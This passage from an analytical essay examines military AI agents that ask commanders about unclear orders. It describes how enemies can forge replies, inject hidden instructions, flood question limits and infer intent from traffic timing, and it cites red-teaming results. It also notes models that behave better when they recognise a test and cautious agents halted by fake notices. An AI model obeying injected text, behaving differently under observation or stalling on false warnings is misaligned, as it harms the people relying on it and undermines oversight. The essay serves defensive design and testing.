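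The agents mostly asked sensible questions. They were probably vulnerable because they expected the reply to contain something they needed, and so treated everything in it as part of the task. Under attack, they often completed both the user's task and the attacker's, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

In these tests, the attacker added something to a genuine answer. Someone posing as the commander could just reply "use force", which contains nothing suspicious. When Sehwag and colleagues put the hostile instruction in the user's own message, it succeeded more than 60% of the time even with several models that had resisted it elsewhere. Agents that never ask are also vulnerable to impersonation, because they too take orders over a radio, but asking adds a moment when the agent expects a message and has reason to act on it.

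These attacks can also reinforce one another. For example, an enemy might jam the real commander's communications and then answer the agent's question in the commander's place. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) argues that an attacker often needs to exploit only the weakest link between what a person intends and what an agent does.

### Learning from the questions

A radio message can reveal its sender's position even when it is encrypted. In the Second World War, German submarines shortened their radio messages to make themselves harder to locate, but Allied direction finders could get a bearing almost instantly. By one estimate, this equipment contributed to 24% of all U-boat sinkings. Germany developed a system that would have sent a message in under half a second, but the war ended before it entered service.

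Encryption does not fully hide a message's contents either. *Whisper Leak* (2025) examined whether an eavesdropper could recognise the topic of encrypted conversations with 28 language models from packet size and timing. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises earlier work in which researchers reconstructed 27% of an assistant's encrypted responses and inferred the topic of 53%. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) extended this research to teams of agents, recording 2,838 of their runs to see whether an observer could identify their task.

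These studies monitored ordinary internet traffic, in which a long answer arrives piece by piece. A military question answered with one letter would give away much less, but its timing might still help an enemy. If the agent transmits whenever a vehicle passes a certain point on the road, an enemy can send several harmless vehicles and learn roughly what makes the agent unsure. The agent's behaviour after each reply would then show what its commander allows.

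Sending messages of equal length at regular intervals would hide which ones contained questions. But the extra transmissions would give direction finders more signals for locating the sender, so this method suits a headquarters that communicates by cable better than a vehicle near the front.

### Agents that do not ask can be deceived too

The table compares the three kinds of agent at the bridge.

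| What the enemy does | Agent that obeys the wording | Agent that infers intent | Agent that asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages a misleading scene | Applies the order to the wrong vehicle | Makes a reasonable guess from false facts | Halts if it notices a doubt, and otherwise acts wrongly |
| Jams the link | Carries on | Carries on | Uses its fallback |
| Forges a message from the commander | Obeys it | Obeys it if it seems to fit the purpose | Obeys it, perhaps more readily just after asking |
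| Listens to its transmissions | Learns from routine reports | Learns from routine reports | Also learns when the agent is in doubt |

Asking protects the agent only from deceptions that leave it in some doubt. A convincing decoy makes the agent confident, so it doesn't ask. On the night before D-Day, Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of dummy parachutists away from the real landing zones to draw German troops after them. The plan depended on the Germans believing the dummies were real, because doubt alone would have achieved less.

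AI agents that act can also be tricked into acting for the enemy. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with instructions hidden in emails, documents and code. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Attacks by Content* (2025) warns that false information can also mislead an agent, even when there is no hidden instruction for a filter to find. In cyber defence, a deceived agent might shut down a service its own side needs.

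False halts may be easier to cause than wrongful actions, since the fake notice stopped Gemini 3 Flash in 86.3% of tasks. The two studies measured different outcomes in different models, so the gap between their results is only suggestive. Still, a cautious agent may not be harder to exploit, because an enemy may succeed against it more often, though with less gain each time.

### When delay is the lesser harm

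In the invented payoffs for the bridge example, if the truck is harmless and the commander wants it turned back, turning it back is worth 10, a halt −8 and opening fire −100. Compared with turning the truck back, a false halt loses 18 and a wrongful shooting loses 110, so the enemy would have to cause roughly six false halts to do as much harm as one shooting. This assumes that a halt only causes delay. If the convoy is within range of enemy artillery, a single halt could do more harm than the shooting.

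In missile defence, there may be no time to ask. Fortune (2024) reported that fire from the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, had sometimes left American sailors just seconds to decide. An enemy who could make a ship's defences stop and ask might sink the ship.

Acting too quickly can also cause harm. In December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two jets from its own strike group for anti-ship missiles, fired at both and shot one down. The Navy later concluded that the decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. Janes reports that the causes included too little joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser.

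In March 2026, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during Iranian air attacks, and the crews all survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* relays later reports that a Kuwaiti fighter, possibly responding to Iranian drones, fired the missiles. On 25 December 2024, a Russian air-defence missile damaged an Azerbaijan Airlines jet on its way to Grozny, and 38 of the 67 people aboard died. Nobody has shown that an enemy planned either mistake.

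Delay usually does less harm than a mistaken attack when the agent might kill civilians or its own side and something else can still stop the threat. When a weapon will arrive before an answer can, waiting is more harmful, so a commander should decide beforehand what the defence may fire at, using criteria such as speed, height and flight path. An enemy can exploit those criteria too, for example by sending cheap decoys that use up expensive missiles, but losing a ship would be worse than wasting the missiles.

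### Checking the answer and the facts

Each answer should carry a digital signature proving who sent it and which question it answers. Ordinary software should check the signature, because a language model might be persuaded to accept a fake one. This would stop anyone without the secret key from impersonating an operator, and stop an enemy from recording a genuine "yes" and sending it again later. It would not help if the enemy captured an operator's device while it was unlocked.

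Filtering the text of answers is less reliable. Sehwag and colleagues tried two defences on Gemini 3 Flash. Removing suspicious passages cut the attack's success rate from 35.7% to 27.0%, and restricting which tools the agent could use next cut it to 23.9%. Limiting the commander's reply to "turn back", "use force", "hold" or "I can't judge" would leave less room for an attack, because nobody could add an instruction to it. A commander who wanted to say more would have to send a new order, which would go through the usual checks.

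The agent can also look for independent confirmation of whatever caused the doubt. Xiao told agents to check an unverified warning against official records or the document itself, rather than stop because of the warning alone. The instructions came with labels showing how far to trust each source. On 15 document tasks with the fake notice, Gemini completed 13% when told to put caution first and 100% when told to verify. GPT-5.4 improved from 33% to 73%. On 16 publishing tasks, verification helped Gemini less, and GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

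Forging the labels made little difference, because agents could still consult the records. When Xiao altered the records, agents stopped in 93% to 100% of the document tasks, which would have been correct if the records had been accurate. An army that relies on such checks must therefore protect its records at least as well as it protects its agents.

An unconfirmed warning can also be true. In January 2024, a drone killed three American soldiers at Tower 22, an outpost in Jordan. Stars and Stripes (2025) reports that the base was told that morning that a militia-linked Telegram channel had posted about plans for a drone attack. An agent that ignored every unconfirmed warning would have ignored that one. Agents should instead treat such warnings as a reason to look harder, ideally with a different kind of sensor.

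The absence of confirmation can also mislead. According to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*, the transponder on the British Tornado shot down in 2003 failed to identify the aircraft as friendly.

### The trouble with limiting questions

Limiting how many questions an agent may ask keeps an enemy from flooding operators with them, but the enemy can use up the limit. Suppose the agent may ask 12 questions an hour. The enemy sends 12 odd but harmless vehicles down the road, followed by a truck the agent would also need to ask about. If the agent then acts on its best reading, the enemy has forced it to guess. If it halts, the enemy gets the delay it wanted.

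An army can make the limit harder to exhaust. It could reserve four of the 12 questions for decisions about force, so that an enemy could not use those up with stalled cars and confusing road signs. The enemy would have to send vehicles that ignored warnings, which is riskier for the drivers and more likely to attract attention. The agent could also ask one question about several vehicles doing the same thing, provided it checks that the answer still fits each one. In Turan's simulation, sending fewer routine actions to the reviewer roughly doubled the flooding the system could withstand, but a large enough flood still got a malicious action approved.

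When the agent reaches its limit on questions, it should notify someone who is not already answering the queue. Otherwise the operator may assume the agent has stopped asking because it has no more doubts.

### Alarms, fallbacks and exercises

A sudden rise in questions is a warning sign. If agents normally send 20 questions an hour, independently of one another, an alarm set at 35 an hour would go off by chance about once in four weeks of continuous operation. It would catch a large flood quickly, but if an enemy raised the average to 30, which would double the mean wait in the earlier queue, the alarm would stay silent in about four hours out of five. Software should therefore also watch for smaller, sustained rises and for many questions about the same place or kind of doubt. The alarm should bring in a person to investigate. If it halted every agent, the enemy would have an even better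 reason to set it off.

Commanders can make fallbacks harder to exploit by keeping them secret, changing them between missions and varying some details at random. Every option in the random choice should be acceptable. Choosing at random between blocking the road and going home would confuse the enemy, but it would leave the road open half the time. Soldiers nearby also need to know what the agent will do, so whether it may fire should never be random. It is safer to vary which drone climbs to look for a signal, how long it waits and where it goes.

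None of these defences deserves much trust until someone has tried to beat it. Sehwag and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to what they see. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested adaptive attacks and found that they could get past published defences against hidden instructions. Directive 3000.09 already requires that weapons work against adaptive adversaries. An exercise for an agent that asks should reward the opposing team for every minute it delays the convoy, as well as for every wrongful shot it provokes. The team should also be able to learn the agent's rules beforehand, since a real enemy may capture a vehicle and read them.

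## How should a rule for asking and escalating be written and tested?

An army that wants an agent to ask about unclear orders has to write down when the agent must ask, who may answer, and what the agent does while it waits for an answer. Without a written rule, testers can't tell whether an agent that didn't ask made a mistake.

### A rule for the bridge

The table gives one possible rule for the agent at the bridge. The rule treats reversible and irreversible steps differently.

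| | Reversible steps, such as moving a drone or a roadblock | Irreversible steps, such as firing at a vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a question | Two readings lead to different actions, and the answer is worth more than the delay | A vehicle ignores the first warning, two kilometres from the bridge |
| Does the agent always need an answer? | No | Yes, however confident it is |
| Who may answer | The operator | The commander who gave the order, or a named deputy, through the operator |
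| Deadline | One minute | Before the vehicle is 300 metres from the bridge |
| What the agent may do meanwhile | Anything that fits both readings | Warn the driver, block the road and alert the convoy |
| Fallback | Act on the likelier reading and report it | Hold fire, keep the road blocked and urge the convoy off the bridge |
| What the system records | The question, the answer and the times | The same, plus the readings considered, the video, who answered and the software version |

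For irreversible steps, the truck's action triggers the question whether or not the agent is in doubt, because an agent that has found only one reading of the order would not otherwise ask. Ordinary software can enforce this part of the rule by keeping the weapon locked until a signed answer arrives, which also removes the incentive to skip the question.

Some steps, like turning back an ambulance, only look reversible. Holding the ambulance at the roadblock until an answer comes would also delay it, so ambulances need their own fallback, such as sending them to soldiers who can search them quickly.

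Writing down the parts of the rule in one place shows whether they are compatible. At 50 kilometres an hour, a truck takes about two minutes to get from the first warning to the 300-metre line. In the earlier queue model, an operator who receives 20 questions an hour would answer only about half of them within two minutes, and here the operator also needs time to reach the commander. Giving the first warning at four kilometres would raise the share answered in time to about 77%. The commander could also settle the question before the convoy leaves.

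### What developers ask of their general models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage that rejects both literal compliance and a model that "privately decides" what somebody really wants. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover every reading where it can. It should check with people who might not stand by their request on reflection, and otherwise seek clarification or offer a safer alternative when needed. Covering every reading works well in a chat, where a model can answer for both the 1967 film and the 2016 one, but the agent at the bridge cannot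 both turn the truck back and fire on it.

An earlier version of the Spec, from OpenAI (2025), comes closer to a usable trigger. It tells the model to identify which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". Its example is a user who says "clean up my desktop" and loses all their files.

Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it published in January 2026 and uses in training. The constitution says the model should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally", look for the most plausible meaning, and ask when there is real ambiguity. It also warns against refusing whenever in doubt, because being unhelpful has downsides too.

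Both developers let the model decide when to ask. That may suit a general assistant, but if the rule is only to ask "as appropriate", a tester could not use it to fail an agent that fired without asking.

It is also doubtful how far either document applies to a model supplied to an army. The constitution covers Anthropic's "mainline, general-access" models, and Askell and colleagues say that some specialised models don't fully fit it. BISI's *Claude's New Constitution* notes that military applications may use different training documents.

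OpenAI's Spec has no such restriction in its public description, but it lets customers change a good deal. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. A defence contractor building an agent would be a developer, and could presumably add its own rules about asking for clarification. Users can also override some of the guidance. Mowshowitz reports that the October revision lets users override the principle of controlling side effects, which previously only OpenAI could change, though this may make little practical difference.

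An army should therefore put its requirements in the contract and enforce the most important ones outside the model. It will find little help with drafting them. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) points out that little independent guidance exists even for general models.

### Can a written rule foresee war?

Many officers would object that no rule written in advance can anticipate a battle. Moltke left tactical details to subordinates for that reason. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that rules for AI often fail to anticipate a situation and can do harm when a model follows them rigidly. They generally prefer to train good judgement.

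But they also say that fixed rules work better when mistakes are so serious that people need to predict and check the model's behaviour, when the model's judgement may not be reliable enough, or when the lack of a firm commitment would encourage others to manipulate it. All three conditions apply to opening fire at the bridge. A mistake could kill a family, models often fill gaps in a request with guesses, and an enemy has reason to talk the agent into shooting. Their argument therefore supports a strict rule about firing and much more freedom over where to place a roadblock.

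Even without a written rule, an agent has a confidence threshold above which it stops asking and acts. Training sets that threshold, possibly by accident, and the next software update may change it. If the threshold is written down as 96%, for example, a commander who disagrees can argue for a different one, which isn't possible when nobody knows the figure.

This reply doesn't show that the written figure is right. People may also keep trusting a number long after the war has changed. The rule should therefore have a review date and depend on as few predictions as possible. For example, "get an answer before firing" is better than "get an answer before firing on trucks" because it also covers tractors and vehicles nobody has seen before.

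### Four measurements

Testers need separate figures for the ways in which asking can go wrong:

- The *missed-question rate* is the share of ambiguous orders on which the agent acts without asking a question that would settle the doubt. "Which convoy?" counts as a miss if the doubt is about force.
- The *needless-question rate* is the share of clear orders on which the agent asks anyway.
- *Time to a usable answer* runs from the moment the agent had enough information to see the doubt until it receives an answer that settles it and still fits the situation. Starting the clock when the agent sends its question would flatter an agent that hesitated first. Testers should also report how many questions never got a usable answer, since an average over the successful ones leaves out the worst cases.
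- *Harm during waiting* is the extra damage compared with an identical run in which the agent had the answer from the start. It might include minutes of delay to the convoy, vehicles that got past the roadblock, and simulated casualties.

Suppose testers give two agents the same 200 orders, of which 100 are ambiguous and 100 are clear. The results below are invented.

| | Quick agent | Cautious agent |
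|---|---|---|
| Missed questions, out of 100 ambiguous orders | 38 | 4 |
| Needless questions, out of 100 clear orders | 2 | 36 |
| Correct decisions, out of 200 | 160 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Points lost if a question costs 2 | 498 | 124 |
| Points lost if a question costs 10 | 210 | 380 |

Both agents are 80% accurate, yet the quick one misses more than nine times as many questions. The last two rows use the earlier bridge payoffs and assume the agent is 70% sure of Reading A on every ambiguous order. When a question deducts 2 points, asking is worth 8 and acting is worth −5, so each missed question loses 13 points, each needless one loses 2, and the cautious agent does much better. When the commander is in a firefight and a question deducts 10 points, a missed question loses 5 points and a needless one loses 10, so the quick agent does better.

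The accuracy figure also depends on the mix of orders. If only one order in twenty were ambiguous, the quick agent's accuracy would rise to 96% and the cautious agent's would fall to 66%, though neither had changed its behaviour. With so few ambiguous orders, the quick agent would lose fewer points even with a penalty of only 2 points per question. That might make it the right choice for moving cameras, but it wouldn't justify letting the agent handle orders about force, where a single miss could lose far more than 13 points. Testers should therefore score those orders separately.

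The test also needs enough ambiguous orders to show that the agent rarely fails to ask when it should. At the usual 95% confidence level, an agent that asks about all 100 ambiguous orders in a test could still have a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 ambiguous orders without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will stop or obtain input, but gives no number. Somebody therefore has to choose one before testing starts, or a programme office under pressure could decide afterwards that 100 orders were enough.

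### Building the tests

In a paired test, like those in *AGENTABSTAIN*, the agent must handle two versions of an order correctly. One version might be "Keep the bridge clear until the convoy is across", and the other might add "Turn traffic back and do not fire." Testers can also keep the wording and change the scene, for example by sending the convoy down another road.

The separate rates are still needed alongside the pair results, because agents that make opposite mistakes can pass the same share of pairs. If each agent's mistakes were independent, the quick agent and the cautious agent would both pass about 61% of pairs.

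Testers also have to check the scoring, because a large test will probably need a language model to judge whether a question addressed the real doubt, and that model can be wrong. In OpenAI's tests of whether models follow the Spec, staff write sample replies, people label them compliant or noncompliant, and staff compare those labels with the results of applying the scoring guide. When the two disagree, reviewers work out whether the fault lies in the guide, the grader's interpretation of it or the human label. Military testers could do the same with questions that officers have labelled useful or useless. They should use a grader from a different model family than the agent, because a grader that misreads an order the same way as the agent would accept the misreading as correct.

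Field tests should include the jamming and poor communications that Directive 3000.09 lists as causes of failure. Testers could run the same orders over several kinds of damaged link:

- *Slow*: the commander's "yes" arrives after a bus has replaced the truck, and the agent must discard it.
- *Intermittent*: the link returns for ten seconds, and the agent must send its most important question first.
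- *One-way*: the agent still hears the commander, but its own messages don't get out. It must start its fallback at the deadline, even though the radio seems to be working.
- *Dead*: nothing gets through, and the agent must do what the rule prescribes without spending the whole time calling for help.

The exercise needs real operators with their normal number of agents, because simulated users cannot show whether the people in the system will cope. It should last several hours, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests. The mix of orders should also be realistic. Operators who know that half the orders are ambiguous will read every question carefully, which they may not do in the field. Before each order goes out, the commander should write down what it means, so that the people running the exercise can later tell whether the operator's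 answer was right.

A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as one did when Chupilkin announced the test. Mowshowitz quotes a rule in OpenAI's new Spec that GPT should treat side effects as real even when a task looks like a simulation or evaluation. The rule is sensible, but a developer's aims are not evidence of how its models behave. An army can get better evidence by disguising some tests as routine work and by comparing the agent's behaviour in exercises with records from operations.

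### Testing again after an update

An agent that passes its tests can fail them after its developer updates the model. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic (too eager to flatter and agree), which went against OpenAI's own Spec. A more sycophantic model could plausibly be less willing to question an order.

Commercial models change quickly. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT on 9 July 2026 and plans to retire it from Chat on 23 December, less than six months later. Models can also change without a new name, as when OpenAI made GPT-6's chat replies more concise for some users on 29 October. A change like that could make an agent omit a question it would have asked before, so the army needs to hear about small updates as well as new models.

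If a programme office lists asking for clarification among the "critical safety features" that Directive 3000.09 requires testers to recheck, every update to the model will require a new test. That test should repeat some orders from the previous one, to reveal any change in the model's behaviour, and add new orders in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones. The contract should also let the army keep using the old model until the new one passes.

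GovAI's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* distinguishes evidence about how a model behaves from evidence about the process its developer followed. The army can collect behavioural evidence itself by testing the model, but only the developer knows whether the latest round of training rewarded the model for finishing tasks without asking.

### Who should choose the thresholds?

The developer knows the model best. It can measure how closely the model's stated confidence matches its success rate, and build in sensible behaviour before the first sale. But it doesn't know what a delay would mean at a particular bridge, and armed forces may not accept its limits. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* says Anthropic signed a $200 million defence contract while objecting to mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy memorandum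 directed that all Pentagon contracts permit "any lawful use". A department that rejects those limits is unlikely to let a company decide when a weapon must ask permission.

A military service can compare results across hundreds of units and run 3,000 test orders. It can also keep units from writing their own rules, which would confuse operators who move between units. But the service is far from local conditions, so a threshold that works in most places could be wrong for a town where truck bombs went off that morning.

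The commander knows about the truck bombs and will be held responsible for the result. The questions also interrupt the commander, who may be tempted to turn them off after a long night.

Military lawyers are best placed to identify actions whose legality depends on facts the order doesn't supply, such as who is in a truck. The agent should always need an answer before taking those actions, rather than asking only when its confidence falls below a threshold. But lawyers don't bear the consequences of a delay as the people in a convoy do, so they shouldn't decide how often a drone asks routine questions, such as where to point its camera.

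It would be sensible for lawyers to list the actions that always need a human's answer, and for the service to set a limit on how often the agent may fail to ask when it should about everything else. The developer would report the measured rate for each version of the model. Commanders could make the agent ask more often for a particular mission, or less often about reversible steps, but could not remove an action from the lawyers' list. If a commander temporarily loosens the rule, the record should include the reason and when the normal rule returns.
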